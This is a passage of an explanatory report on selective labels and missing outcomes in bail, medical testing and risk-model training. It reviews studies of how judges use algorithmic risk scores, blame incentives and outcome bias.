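N is unknown, but random assignment makes it about the same in both groups, so it cancels out when the groups are compared. Whatever N is, the advice leads to 6 more failures and 34 fewer needless detentions, or 28 fewer errors in total. If the court considers a failure worse than a needless detention, it can give failures more weight in the sum.

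The method assumes that the advice affects defendants only through the judge's decision. If a judge told a defendant about a high score, the defendant might behave differently, which would spoil the comparison. Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, and found that advice from the PSA did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy.

The same trial gives only bounds for an algorithm acting alone. In the group without advice, the unknown outcomes that matter come from the 89 of 943 cases in which the judge required cash bail and the PSA recommended release without it. D'Amour points out that researchers can narrow the bounds by combining outcomes from both groups, and that this improves on contraction, which relies only on the most lenient decision-maker.

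### The same gap in medical testing

Doctors usually give a definitive test, such as a biopsy, to people whose first test was positive. Measuring the first test's accuracy among those people alone gives a distorted answer, an error known as verification bias. Begg and Greenes analysed this bias in 1983, long before computer scientists wrote about selective labels. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) describes the two problems as closely related.

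Suppose 100 of 1,000 people have a disease. The first test finds 70 of them and also gives 90 healthy people a positive result. Doctors verify all 160 positives but only one in ten of the 840 negatives, chosen at random. Sensitivity is the share of diseased people who test positive, and specificity is the share of healthy people who test negative.

| | Diseased: positive / negative | Healthy: positive / negative | Sensitivity | Specificity |
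|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone (the truth) | 70 / 30 | 90 / 810 | 70% | 90% |
| Verified people only | 70 / 3 | 90 / 81 | 96% | 47% |
| Each verified negative counted ten times | 70 / 30 | 90 / 810 | 70% | 90% |

Among people whose disease status was verified, the test seems to miss almost no disease, because doctors never checked most of the people it missed. Its false alarm rate also seems much higher than it is. Counting each verified person with a negative test ten times corrects both figures, since each one represents ten people with that result. In a real study the estimate would be less exact, because it would depend on just three verified cases of missed disease.

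The correction needs to account for how doctors chose which negatives to verify. If they verified the 84 people who looked most unwell, they might find 12 with the disease instead of 3. Counting each of those 12 ten times would imply 120 missed cases and a sensitivity of 37%, far below the true 70%. If the doctors had recorded who looked unwell, an analyst could give that group its own smaller weight. Analysts can also predict the missing results from similar patients. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) combines such predictions with weights in a doubly robust estimator, which can give the right answer if either the predictions or the weights are right. The predictions and weights both still depend on the relevant facts having been recorded.

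A clinic can collect missing outcomes more easily than a court can, because it only has to test a small random sample of patients with negative results, while a court would have to release people it had decided to detain.

### Models trained on selected outcomes

A risk score or AI flag built from incomplete records can be wrong about the cases whose outcomes are missing. According to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), a model trained on released defendants estimates the chance of failure among people judges chose to release, which can differ from the chance among all defendants. Suppose judges release people with long criminal records only when relatives promise to bring them to court, and the files list the convictions but not the promises. The model would rate people with long records as fairly safe, and the court would then use those ratings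 for people with no relatives to help them.

Schubert and colleagues found a reversal of this kind in heart disease. They trained three models to read electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, using patients whose doctors had ordered catheterisation, an invasive examination of the heart's arteries. Doctors usually order this test for a patient with a normal-looking ECG only if something else worries them, such as symptoms or a blood result. A normal-looking ECG can therefore become a sign of disease among tested patients, though not among patients in general.

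The researchers measured accuracy by the AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with the outcome than to one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. Among catheterised patients, the AUC for predicting who would receive a stent or bypass was 0.74 to 0.77. Among untested patients, the AUC for predicting serious cardiac events over the next 30 days was 0.38 to 0.48, so the models tended to give lower scores to patients who had these events than to those who did not.

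The two groups had different outcome measures, and a cardiac event within 30 days is an imperfect sign of missed disease. This may explain part of the drop, but probably not all of it, because models trained at another hospital to recognise types of heart attack had an AUC of 0.68 to 0.71 for the same events in the same untested patients. A model trained there on unstable angina, which often does not show on an ECG, had the lowest AUC, at 0.31.

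Some datasets record an unknown outcome as a negative one. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) studies data in which untested patients are labeled healthy. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 people in each of two groups have a disease, and doctors test 80% of one group and 40% of the other at random. The records would show 80 cases per 1,000 people in the first group and 40 in the second, and a model trained on them would underestimate the second group's risk as half that of the first. If doctors then used the model to decide whom to test, they would test even fewer people in the second group.

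Retraining on new data may not help when a model's own decisions determine which outcomes its developers see. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) illustrates this with a simple example in which everyone would succeed if accepted, but the model accepts only one type of person, who makes up a tenth of the population. Every new result confirms that this type succeeds, so retraining strengthens the preference, and the model never receives evidence about the other 90%. A model with full data would treat both types alike. Valdrighi and colleagues propose retraining against the worst outcomes that rejected people could plausibly have had, which came close to retraining with complete data in a lending simulation. This requires knowing a plausible range for the missing outcomes, and it offers little protection if the only safe range is 0% to 100%.

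Arnold and colleagues used their extrapolation to correct a model in New York, which reduced the average squared error by about 12.5% compared with a model trained only on released defendants. But they calculated the error from the same extrapolated quantities, so the improvement is only as reliable as the extrapolation. The correction barely changed a gap of 2.5 percentage points between the scores of Black and white defendants who were equally likely to fail. To remove that gap, they had to make a separate adjustment to inputs such as prior convictions.

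An auditor may be able to judge a model without filling in the missing outcomes. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) ask whether a different algorithm could be more accurate for two groups of people without being less fair. For some measures of accuracy and fairness, they can test whether any possible set of missing outcomes would justify the existing algorithm. If none would, they construct an alternative that is better whatever the missing outcomes are. They need to assume that the recorded facts explain which outcomes are missing in order to locate the best available algorithms exactly. The paper is a preliminary draft with no application to real data.

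When an outcome can never be observed, some researchers ask experts to estimate it. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, studied 2,497 patients after cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them, nobody could know whether they would have recovered with continued treatment, because doctors had withdrawn or limited life support or another fatal condition had intervened. In the past, researchers often counted such patients as having had a bad outcome, which trained models to predict when doctors give up. Shen and colleagues instead used the judgements of three to five experts per patient. Training the model to agree more closely with the experts generally made it less accurate for patients whose outcomes were known. This could be because the experts were wrong or because the two groups of patients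 differ, and it is impossible to tell which from the data.

### Unrecorded reasons, unanimous judges and random release

The most common objection to these estimates is that decision-makers act on unrecorded information, which is a serious problem for reweighting. Schubert and colleagues simulated the reversal they had found in ECG models and could not correct it with weights based only on the information available to the model. Weights based on the true chance of testing, which included the information hidden from the model, did correct it, but nobody knows those chances outside a simulation. *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law* (2025) tests nine ways of filling in missing decisions by a human rights court and says the assumption that the data include every relevant factor "cannot be verified".

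Comparing judges who are assigned cases by lottery avoids much of this problem, because the lottery balances their caseloads on both recorded and unrecorded factors. It cannot help with defendants whom every judge detains, such as those facing a certain charge, because no records show how they would have behaved if released. For this reason, *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* argues that standard corrections often fail even when the analyst has all the information the experts had. It suggests learning from the experts where they all agree, by treating a unanimous rejection as correct. The same assumption made people too cautious in Elwin and colleagues' experiment, and it is safe only if the experts agree because of their expertise and not because they share a mistake.

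A court could measure the failure rate of such defendants by releasing a few of them at random. Suppose a city detains 10,000 people a year and releases 500 of them by lottery. If 30% miss a hearing or are arrested again, the city learns the failure rate of its detained defendants to within about 4 percentage points. Those 150 failures may include crimes with victims, while the other 350 people avoid a needless stay in jail. A judge may reasonably refuse to release someone who seems dangerous just to measure a failure rate, and a city that excluded the most serious charges would learn nothing about defendants who face them. But assigning judges by rota already makes a borderline defendant's freedom depend partly on chance, and nobody chose those odds deliberately.

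Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, works out when it is worth accepting cases to learn from their outcomes. In his model, cases are indistinguishable, each acceptance brings a gain or a loss, and rejections provide no information. If later gains count for less than immediate ones, the best policy accepts readily at first, becomes stricter as evidence accumulates, and may eventually stop accepting for good. Even an ideal decision-maker can therefore make the lasting error of the hot stove effect. If decisions continue indefinitely and later gains count as much as immediate ones, the best policy never stops accepting cases altogether. Wei counts neither gain nor loss from a rejection, so a court that counted the harm of jailing someone needlessly would set a lower bar for release than his model does. Random releases also need not give everyone the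 same chance of release. *Hidden Tails* (2026) ranks missing outcomes by how much uncertainty each would remove relative to the cost of collecting it, so that an institution can collect the most useful ones first.

Another objection is that the estimate helps the institution but not the person who decided. Judge A can learn that about 70 of 100 detentions were needless, but not which 70, so the judge can't study those cases for signs that a defendant would have come to court. The overall figure could still correct a judge who believes that all 100 would certainly have missed court. It could also help a court change its release guidelines, even if no judge learns anything from it.

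All these methods assume that someone could in principle discover the missing outcome. A platform could copy the clinic's approach cheaply, and without putting anyone at risk, by re-examining one in ten of the posts that moderators left up and counting each error ten times. But the second reviewer would apply the same ambiguous rule, so the platform would get a precise estimate of how often reviewers disagree without learning how often its moderators are wrong.

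## The view that incentives and disputed standards matter more than missing outcomes

Sceptics of the feedback explanation expect that judges given an accurate estimate of every defendant's risk would still detain many of the same people. A judge who knows the risk may detain someone to avoid blame, or for a reason that isn't in the court's data. Sceptics also doubt that people learn the right lesson from the outcomes they do see.

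### Uneven blame

A judge's decision to release someone may make the news if that person then commits a violent crime, but nobody finds out when a judge detains someone who would have come to court. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) describes a similar imbalance in medicine, where a doctor who orders an unnecessary test may face a penalty from an insurer but probably not a malpractice suit.

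Suppose the public considers a failure, meaning a missed hearing or a new arrest, four times as bad as a needless detention, and a judge has 100 defendants who each have a 15% chance of failing. If a needless detention counts as one unit of harm, releasing everyone leads to about 15 failures, or 60 units, while detaining everyone leads to about 85 needless detentions, or 85 units, so the judge should release them. But if fear of headlines makes a failure feel nine times as bad as a needless detention, releasing everyone amounts to 135 units for the judge, who therefore detains all 100. More feedback would not help, because this judge already knows that about 85 of them would not have failed.

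The highest risk at which a judge will release someone follows from the two costs:

release limit = cost of a needless detention ÷ (cost of a needless detention + cost of a failure)

The public's costs give a limit of 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20%, and the judge's give 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%.

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, gives examples of officials under this kind of pressure. A Milwaukee district attorney faced calls for his removal over low bail for a man who later committed a lethal crime. The calls came partly because the bail did not match the risk assessment. Albright also cites a finding by Angelova and colleagues that judges became harsher after police arrested an unrelated local defendant for a violent crime. The judges may have feared more scrutiny, but they may also have raised their estimates of risk.

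### Kentucky's bail recommendations

A change in Kentucky law let Albright study what happens when judges receive a recommendation but little new information. Court officers scored each defendant from 0 to 24 on a checklist, mostly about criminal history. Scores of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high. Within a day of booking, an officer phoned a judge, who set bail within minutes. The judge could hear the risk level but not the score.

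In June 2011, a new law recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money, which Albright calls lenient bail. The law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and did not change how risk was scored. A judge could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as short as "flight risk".

Albright analysed about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. She left out offences for which police were to issue citations under the same law instead of making arrests, because removing those cases from the courts could have changed the mix of defendants. After the law took effect, the rate of lenient bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by 15 percentage points relative to the rate for high-risk defendants, an increase of about half from the starting rate of 31%.

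But the law also required judges to consider the risk level, where before they could ignore it. To separate the effect of this change from that of the recommendation, Albright compared defendants just below and just above each boundary between risk levels. The table shows how much more often those just below the boundary received lenient bail.

| Boundary | Gap before the law | Gap after the law | Change |
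|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate (the law recommends lenient bail on both sides) | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points, not statistically significant |
| Moderate to high (the law recommends it only below the boundary) | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |

At the low-to-moderate boundary, only the label differs. The gap before the law was about 80% of the gap afterwards, which suggests that judges had already used the risk levels in about 80% of cases. Some of the 6.2-point change at the other boundary may therefore come from judges hearing the levels for the first time. After allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation had an effect of 4.6 to 6.2 points. Only 16% of defendants with a score of 14 received lenient bail, so this is an increase of 30 to 40% for marginal cases.

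She also looked at people accused of misdemeanours who had a score of zero. Judges could see that these defendants were low risk with little help from a label, yet the rate of lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

Albright interprets the results as a change in liability, because the legislature shares the blame if a defendant fails after a judge has followed the recommendation. This is plausible, but she did not measure how much judges feared blame. The labels gave only relative risk, so judges may have inferred from the recommendation that "moderate" meant less danger than they had thought. This new information would explain little about the defendants with a score of zero. Other judges may have deferred to the legislature. The estimate for marginal cases relies on less than three months of data from before the law, and it doesn't show whether the additional lenient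 decisions were good.

Albright also cites two studies with similar findings. Hausman (2024) found that release rates in US immigration detention fell by half after the authorities removed release recommendations from their software, though the software's predictions changed at the same time. Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) found that even miscalculated sentencing recommendations affected sentences.

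### Recommendations as defaults

In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, a recommendation acts as a default, and a decision-maker who departs from it and turns out to be wrong suffers an extra penalty, such as an audit or public criticism. In Albright's account, a failure also brings a smaller penalty if the decision-maker followed lenient advice. The table applies both ideas to the judge with the 10% limit, using invented figures. A needless detention always counts as a loss of 1.

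| Advice | Cost to the judge if a released defendant fails | Release limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 10% |
| Detain | 19, because the judge ignored a warning | 5% |
| Release | 4, because others share the blame | 20% |

Suppose the tool recommends detention, but the judge has met the defendant's employer in court and, after taking the tool's warning into account, puts the risk at 8%. The judge would release the defendant but detains them for fear of the extra penalty, so the information from the employer does not affect the decision. McLaughlin and Spiess show that this loss of information can be large enough to make advice worse than no advice. The penalty matters most in hard cases, where either choice could easily be wrong, and has no effect when the judge is certain of the outcome.

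They suggest that when people follow one recommendation too readily, designers have the tool give it less often, or give no recommendation in borderline cases. They also note that pressure to follow advice can improve decisions if the decision-maker's priorities already differ from the public's. In the table, advice to release brings the judge's limit back to the public's 20%.

People may treat advice as a default for reasons other than fear of blame. They often feel losses more strongly than equal gains, and they may judge their results against what the advice would have achieved. If losses count double, an error made against the advice feels twice as bad, even if nobody else hears of it. Departing from advice could also be a nuisance whatever the outcome, as when a Kentucky judge had to give a reason for doing so. If the judge minded that nuisance as much as one needless detention, the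 release limit would rise from 10% to 20%, the same shift as in the table. Albright's results are therefore stronger evidence that recommendations change incentives than that liability in particular is the reason.

### Aims that the data leave out

A judge may also have aims that an analyst doesn't measure, which Kleinberg and colleagues call omitted payoffs. Suppose an analyst counts only missed hearings. A judge releases an accused shoplifter with a 30% chance of missing court but detains someone with a 10% chance who is accused of threatening a former partner. The judge seems to have mistakenly detained the lower-risk defendant, but may have been thinking about the former partner's safety.

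Age is a common example. McLaughlin and Spiess cite Stevenson and Doleac (2019), who found that judges were reluctant to follow harsh recommendations for young defendants and lenient ones for older defendants. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that judges were following a long-standing sentencing norm that treats youth as a reason for mercy. A judge who follows this norm may know that a young defendant is likely to reoffend and accept the risk. That possibility makes it harder to interpret judges' overrides, which Angelova and colleagues say could reflect either useful private information or human bias and error.

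In Kentucky, the legislature and the judges seem to have disagreed about how much risk to accept. About 90% of defendants had low or moderate scores, but only 32% of all defendants received lenient bail before the law. According to Albright, the legislature would have had to recommend lenient bail only for scores below 4, instead of below 14, to match what judges were already doing. Both cut-offs can use the same ranking of defendants by risk. Choosing between them means deciding how many people to keep in jail to prevent one failure, and better data on outcomes cannot settle that. Content moderators can face a similar problem when they disagree about what a rule covers.

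Omitted payoffs could justify almost any decision, so researchers need a way to test for them. Kleinberg and colleagues simulated replacing judges' choices with an algorithm's and found that crime could fall by up to 24.7% without jailing more people. Every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the algorithm could reduce racial disparities at the same time. A judge who cared mainly about violence or racial equality would have reason to prefer the algorithm's choices. The simulation is less informative about a judge who wanted to protect a defendant's job or children.

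The law may also rule out some aims. If it tells judges to consider only the risk of missed hearings and new arrests, a judge who detains people to punish them is breaking the law, however accurate the judge's predictions are. That judge needs legal supervision more than outcome feedback.

### Outcome bias and hindsight bias

Even when people learn a decision's outcome, they may draw the wrong conclusion from it. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result even when the result adds no information about how good the decision was. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 ("incorrect and inexcusable") to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from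 the operation. In some versions he lived and in others he died, and every version stated the relevant odds.

In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people online, each of whom read only one version. The table gives the average ratings from both experiments.

| Who chose the operation | Patient lived | Patient died |
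|---|---|---|
| Physician, 1988 | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Patient, 1988 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Physician, 2023 | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| Patient, 2023 | 1.76 | 0.90 |

In the 1988 experiment, students rated the successful version higher in 44% of all matched pairs, the failed version higher in 9%, and both the same in the rest. Some said they remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, which may explain why the effect was larger in the 2023 experiment. Most people in the 2023 experiment said that outcomes should count when judging a decision, but the 44 who said outcomes should not count still gave an average rating of 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a failure.

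Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, after learning an outcome, that it was more predictable than it was. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, Fischhoff (1975) asked people to judge the likelihood of events in written scenarios. Telling them that an event had happened made it seem more likely, even when the report was false, and changed which details they considered relevant. In two further experiments, people given such a report overestimated what they would have known without it and what others had known without it. Fischhoff argued that people who are unaware of this effect have trouble learning from the past.

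Together, these biases could make outcome feedback a source of error. A judge who releases someone with a 15% chance of failing, and later learns that the person failed, may remember the risk as obvious and regard the release as a mistake. A radiologist who knows where a cancer later appeared may likewise overestimate how visible it was on an old mammogram. Aiyer and colleagues cite a study of basketball coaches, who were more likely to change their strategy after a loss, even when the loss was so narrow that they could learn little from it.

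This is a good argument against learning from single cases, but a weaker one against outcome feedback in general. Baron and Hershey accept that people can learn the odds from outcomes when they make many similar decisions, just as they can learn how many cards in an unknown deck are red by drawing from it. Experience may help too, since Aiyer and colleagues cite research suggesting that outcome bias is weaker among senior medical staff.

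### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations lead to different predictions about what would change judges' decisions:

| Change | If missing outcomes are the main cause | If incentives are the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Give judges accurate failure rates but leave the blame as it is | Many decisions change | Few decisions change |
| Reduce the blame for failures after release but add no information | Few decisions change | Many decisions change |

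If the main cause is a disagreement about aims, neither change would have much effect. Kentucky's law comes close to the change in the second row, and its large effect fits the incentives explanation. But Kentucky did not try the change in the first row, so the result does not show that accurate failure rates would have had little effect.

Researchers could also ask judges what share of the people they detain would fail if released, and compare the answers with estimates based on more lenient judges' records. Judges who detain too many people because they lack feedback should overestimate this share, while those who do so because they fear blame could estimate it accurately.

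In bail cases, missing outcomes and uneven blame can both make judges too strict, but in breast screening they can have opposite effects. A radiologist who learns mostly about false alarms may recall too few women, whereas one who fears a lawsuit over a missed cancer may recall too many.

### Why only visible errors attract blame

Missing outcomes help to explain why blame is uneven, which weakens the sceptics' argument. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that a judge who jails a low-risk defendant may escape scrutiny because nobody sees how that person would have behaved outside jail. In Albright's model, judges face some penalty for detaining people because nobody can confirm that a detention was right, but the penalty is the same whether or not the detention was needless. If the public could see which detentions were needless, judges might have as much to fear from detaining people as from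 releasing them.

Fear of blame can also cause more outcomes to go missing. When judges detain more people to protect themselves, courts have fewer records of how such people behave after release, which makes it harder to show that the detentions were unnecessary. A recommendation like Kentucky's could have the opposite effect by leading judges to release more people, whose outcomes the court can then record.

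Even when errors become visible, some may still attract more blame than others. A court can estimate how many of a judge's detentions were needless but cannot identify which ones, so a newspaper would have no particular person to write about. Radiologists' false alarms are visible within weeks, and each involves a known patient, yet a missed cancer is still much more likely to lead to a lawsuit.

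## Do judges who use risk scores learn from the outcomes they see?

If judges learn from outcomes, experienced judges should make fewer mistakes than new ones, and most of the remaining mistakes should be needless detentions, because nobody sees what a detained defendant would have done if released. Studies of pretrial courts don't fully support either prediction.

### What reaches the judge

The mid-Atlantic city that Angelova and colleagues study was one of the first places in the United States to use a risk-scoring tool. Before the hearing, the judge receives a report with a recommendation and two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. The tool recommends release without conditions for about 25% of defendants, release with phone or in-person check-ins for 59%, and detention for the 16% with the highest new-arrest score. The report also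 lists facts that the tool does not use, such as the defendant's race, address and detailed charges. A pretrial officer can add warnings, for example that the defendant threatens a victim, and can recommend overriding the tool if a supervisor agrees. Officers recommended an override in about 8% of cases, nearly always in favor of detention.

Judges generally decide based on this report before the hearing, which takes place by video and usually lasts less than five minutes. They typically ask the defendant no questions, and the prosecutor is almost never present. Judges therefore have little chance to notice anything the report leaves out.

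Judges also have little chance to see how their own decisions turn out. About 60 judges share the court's day and night shifts, so when police arrest someone for a serious crime during pretrial release, a different judge usually hears the new case. Angelova and colleagues mention no routine report telling judges what the defendants they released went on to do. They suggest that regular feedback about defendants who failed on release might help, which implies that judges were not getting it.

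The city used this version of its tool from 2016 until March 2020, when the pandemic stopped in-person interviews. None of the American studies in this section covers later decisions, so they can't show how judges respond to the scores courts use in 2025 and 2026.

### An algorithm with the same gap in its records

Kleinberg and colleagues compared New York City's judges with an algorithm that the judges never saw. The algorithm learned from the records of released defendants which facts, such as current charges and earlier arrests, were associated with missing court. It did not use race. The researchers used differences in strictness between judges to simulate its choices.

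Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that the algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. In a court that detained 280 of every 1,000 defendants, close to New York's rate, the second option would mean up to 117 fewer people in jail. "Crime" here mainly means missed hearings. Missing court was the only legal ground for detention in the city's non-felony cases, according to a US government digest of the paper. The simulation also treats each decision as release or detention, whereas judges often set bail without knowing whether the defendant can pay it.

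The algorithm also lacked outcomes for detained defendants, yet it ranked defendants by risk better than the judges did. The missing outcomes therefore cannot fully explain the judges' errors, because the records of released defendants contained useful lessons that the judges had not learned. But the algorithm could draw on years of records from the whole city, while each judge handled a small share of the cases and may have heard the outcomes of only a few.

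### Mistakes about the safest and riskiest defendants

A judge who disagrees with an algorithm may have other aims or better information. Rambachan and Ludwig, in their 2024 report for the University of Chicago Crime Lab, looked for decisions that neither could justify. They studied the 25 busiest judges in the New York data, each of whom had heard at least 5,000 cases between 2008 and 2013. Their test has four steps:

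1. Predict each defendant's chance of missing court, using defendants released by other judges, and sort defendants into ten risk groups.
2. Count how often the people a judge released from each group missed court.
3. Use the records of the most lenient judges to find the highest possible rate among the people that judge detained.
4. Compare the groups, looking only at defendants of the same race and age band.

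Suppose a judge releases some young defendants from the riskiest group, and 40% of them miss court. The same judge detains some young defendants from the safest group, at most 20% of whom would have missed court if released. A judge may be lenient or strict with young defendants, but no single limit on acceptable risk for them explains both decisions. Unrecorded information doesn't explain them either, because a judge who used it well would not have released the riskier people and detained the safer ones.

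At least 5 of the 25 judges (20%) failed this test, after a correction for the risk of false alarms from testing many judges. The share was 32% when the researchers let the judges' aims depend on race and whether the charge was a felony, instead of race and age. When they counted new arrests as well as missed hearings, at least 64% failed. Passing means only that some set of aims could justify a judge's decisions, not that the judge is accurate.

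Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports the same "at least 20%" figure from a journal article by Rambachan. That article is also about New York City judges, so it does not independently confirm the figure.

The largest inconsistencies all involved the two safest or two riskiest of the ten groups. When the researchers tested only the six groups in between, every judge passed. Judges underreacted to risk, treating the safest and riskiest defendants as more alike than the records justified. The largest inconsistency concerned Black defendants for 75% of the judges who failed in the version that allowed for age, and for 93% of those who failed in the version that allowed for felony charges.

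These judges had plenty of practice, so a large caseload is evidently not enough to remove such errors. It is harder to tell whether the errors lie where outcomes are hidden, because the test compares a detention with a release and cannot show which was wrong. In the example above, if the judge's proper release limit is 10%, only the releases were mistakes. If it is 30%, both the releases and the detentions were, and if it is 45%, only the detentions were.

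Rambachan and Ludwig warn that their result depends on which aims they assume judges could have. A judge might be reluctant to jail a parent, for instance, and the data don't record family circumstances. They also found that replacing the inconsistent judges with a statistical rule would improve decisions under most, but not all, of the weights they gave to the harm of a needless detention. New York changed its pretrial law in 2019, so its judges may now make different mistakes.

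### Overrides at the same release rate

The New York studies provide little evidence about what judges do with an algorithm's advice. Angelova and colleagues, in a study since published in the *Review of Economic Studies*, examined 37,855 cases and 62 judges who were given a score and a recommendation. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

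The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, to avoid mistaking strictness for skill. For a judge who releases 80% of defendants, they estimated how many failures there would be if the court released the 80% with the lowest scores. Some of those people were in jail, so the estimate relied on extrapolation, as in New York. A judge who follows the algorithm's ranking will match it exactly, whatever release rate the judge prefers, so any difference in failures comes from disagreement about which defendants are risky.

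The table shows the results for the whole court. A failure is a missed hearing or a new arrest.

| Who goes home | Share of defendants released | Failure rate of those released |
|---|---|---|
| Those the judges released | 83% | 15.9% (recorded) |
| Those the algorithm recommended releasing | 84.5% | 13.8% (estimated) |
| Everyone | 100% | 14.7% (estimated) |

The people the judges released failed slightly more often than all defendants would have. By the base rate equation, the people they detained would have failed only about 9% of the time, so on the whole the judges detained the safer defendants. This result is sensitive to the estimated failure rate for all defendants, which has a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. If the true rate were 16.7%, the detained group would have failed about 21% of the time, and the judges would have done better than chance.

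Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Across all judges, overrides raised the failure rate by 2.4 percentage points. They also estimate that 69% of judges did worse than they would have by choosing at random, but the margin of error on this figure runs from about 42% to 97%. The finding that most judges did worse than the algorithm is much more certain. It held when the researchers looked separately at missed hearings, new arrests and violent arrests. It also held for defendants of different races, ages and education levels, with at least 74% of judges doing worse than the algorithm in every group. Unmeasured aims are therefore unlikely to explain this finding.

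Judges who performed better in their earlier cases tended to perform better in their later ones. The researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half and, after allowing for chance, found a correlation of 0.64 between performance in the two. A judge who was predicted to be 1 point worse than the algorithm in the earlier half was about 0.7 points worse in the later half. That estimate is too imprecise to show whether weak judges improved a little or not at all. Years of experience had no statistically significant link with performance, although a study of 62 judges could have missed a modest benefit.

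### What the better judges do differently

About 10% of the judges did better than the algorithm. The data are too noisy to identify them individually, so Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into those very likely to be worse than the algorithm and the rest. The failure rate was 3.5 percentage points above the algorithm's in the first group and 1.5 points below it in the second. The two groups overrode the tool about equally often, and for defendants who were similar on the tool's inputs.

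The better and weaker judges differed in how they used information that the tool ignores. The weaker judges were less willing to release people with no phone number or an out-of-state address, although neither fact was a particularly good sign of risk. They were more willing to release people who were accused of violence against an adult or had a warning added by an officer, both of which did predict failure. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones reported giving more weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources, and less to race.

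The better judges also set different conditions. At the same risk score, they were about 10 percentage points less likely to require money bail, 13 points more likely to order supervision and 9 points more likely to impose drug or alcohol conditions. If treatment or supervision helps some people stay out of trouble, these judges' better results may come partly from what happened after release and not only from skill, as with the judge whose court sends reminders.

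None of this shows that the better judges had learned more from outcomes. They did not have significantly more years of experience and were no more likely to have a law degree. Only previous work in law enforcement predicted performance, with former police officers about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

The weaker judges did become harsher after one kind of outcome, a violent-crime arrest during pretrial release. Over the four shifts after such a case, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rate did not change significantly. Across all judges, the release rate fell by 10 percentage points for non-white defendants and hardly at all for white defendants. Failure rates among those released barely changed, which suggests that the extra detentions were not well targeted, though this estimate is imprecise.

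One rare crime, usually after a colleague's decision, is almost no evidence about the next defendant, so these judges seem to have drawn the wrong lesson from a real outcome. But their release rates returned to normal by the fourth shift, whereas the hot stove effect predicts that people who stop doing something after a bad experience will keep avoiding it. Judges in this city kept releasing most defendants, so they could still see better outcomes.

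### Less racial bias among experienced judges

The best evidence that judges might learn comes from Miami and Philadelphia. In *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Yang (2017) tested whether judges hold Black and white defendants to the same standard. They compared borderline defendants, whom a lenient judge would release and a slightly stricter one would detain. If judges apply the same risk limit to everyone, borderline defendants of both races should be rearrested at the same rate. In the November 2017 draft, borderline white defendants were 19.8 percentage points more likely to be rearrested than borderline Black defendants, so judges had held Black defendants to a lower risk limit.

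The researchers found the most bias among the least experienced part-time judges, and less among full-time judges and more experienced part-time judges. Philadelphia's bail judges do the job full-time, while the Miami judges in the study were trial judges who covered weekend bail shifts once or twice a year. The published version, Arnold, Dobbie and Yang (2018) in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, also reports substantially more bias among inexperienced and part-time judges.

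In a later correction, Arnold, Dobbie and Yang (2020) define a judge as racially biased if accurate predictions alone cannot explain the judge's decisions. This definition covers both hostility and honest error. They think error is the more likely cause, because Black and white judges both showed bias against Black defendants. The researchers found no bias against Hispanic defendants, who, unlike Black defendants, were not significantly overrepresented among those with the highest predicted risk. Judges may have noticed a real difference among the riskiest defendants and exaggerated it into a belief about Black defendants in general. Seeing outcomes could correct such a belief but would do little about hostility.

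Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, also found that New York City judges released white and Black defendants at different rates even when their potential for misconduct was the same. They attribute two-thirds of the city's gap in release rates between the two groups to this disparate impact.

### Learning, selection or departure

Experienced judges may be less biased because they learned on the job, but they may also have been different from the start. Records that followed the same judges for many years could help to tell these explanations apart:

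| Explanation | What the records would show |
|---|---|
| Judges learn | Each judge's bias falls with time on the job |
| Courts used to appoint different people | Each judge's bias stays the same, and recent recruits start with more of it |
| Biased judges leave | Each judge's bias stays the same, and those who leave early have more of it |

Comparing experienced judges with new ones cannot show which of the three explanations is right, because all three predict the same difference. The comparison between cities is even harder to interpret. Philadelphia's judges have more practice than Miami's weekend judges, but they also chose a specialist job and work in a different court with different defendants.

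If the Miami judges did learn, they may have learned from something other than bail outcomes. A judge who covers two weekend shifts a year works only 20 in a decade. The same judge spends weekdays in a trial court and may learn from seeing which defendants come back there, or from colleagues and lawyers.

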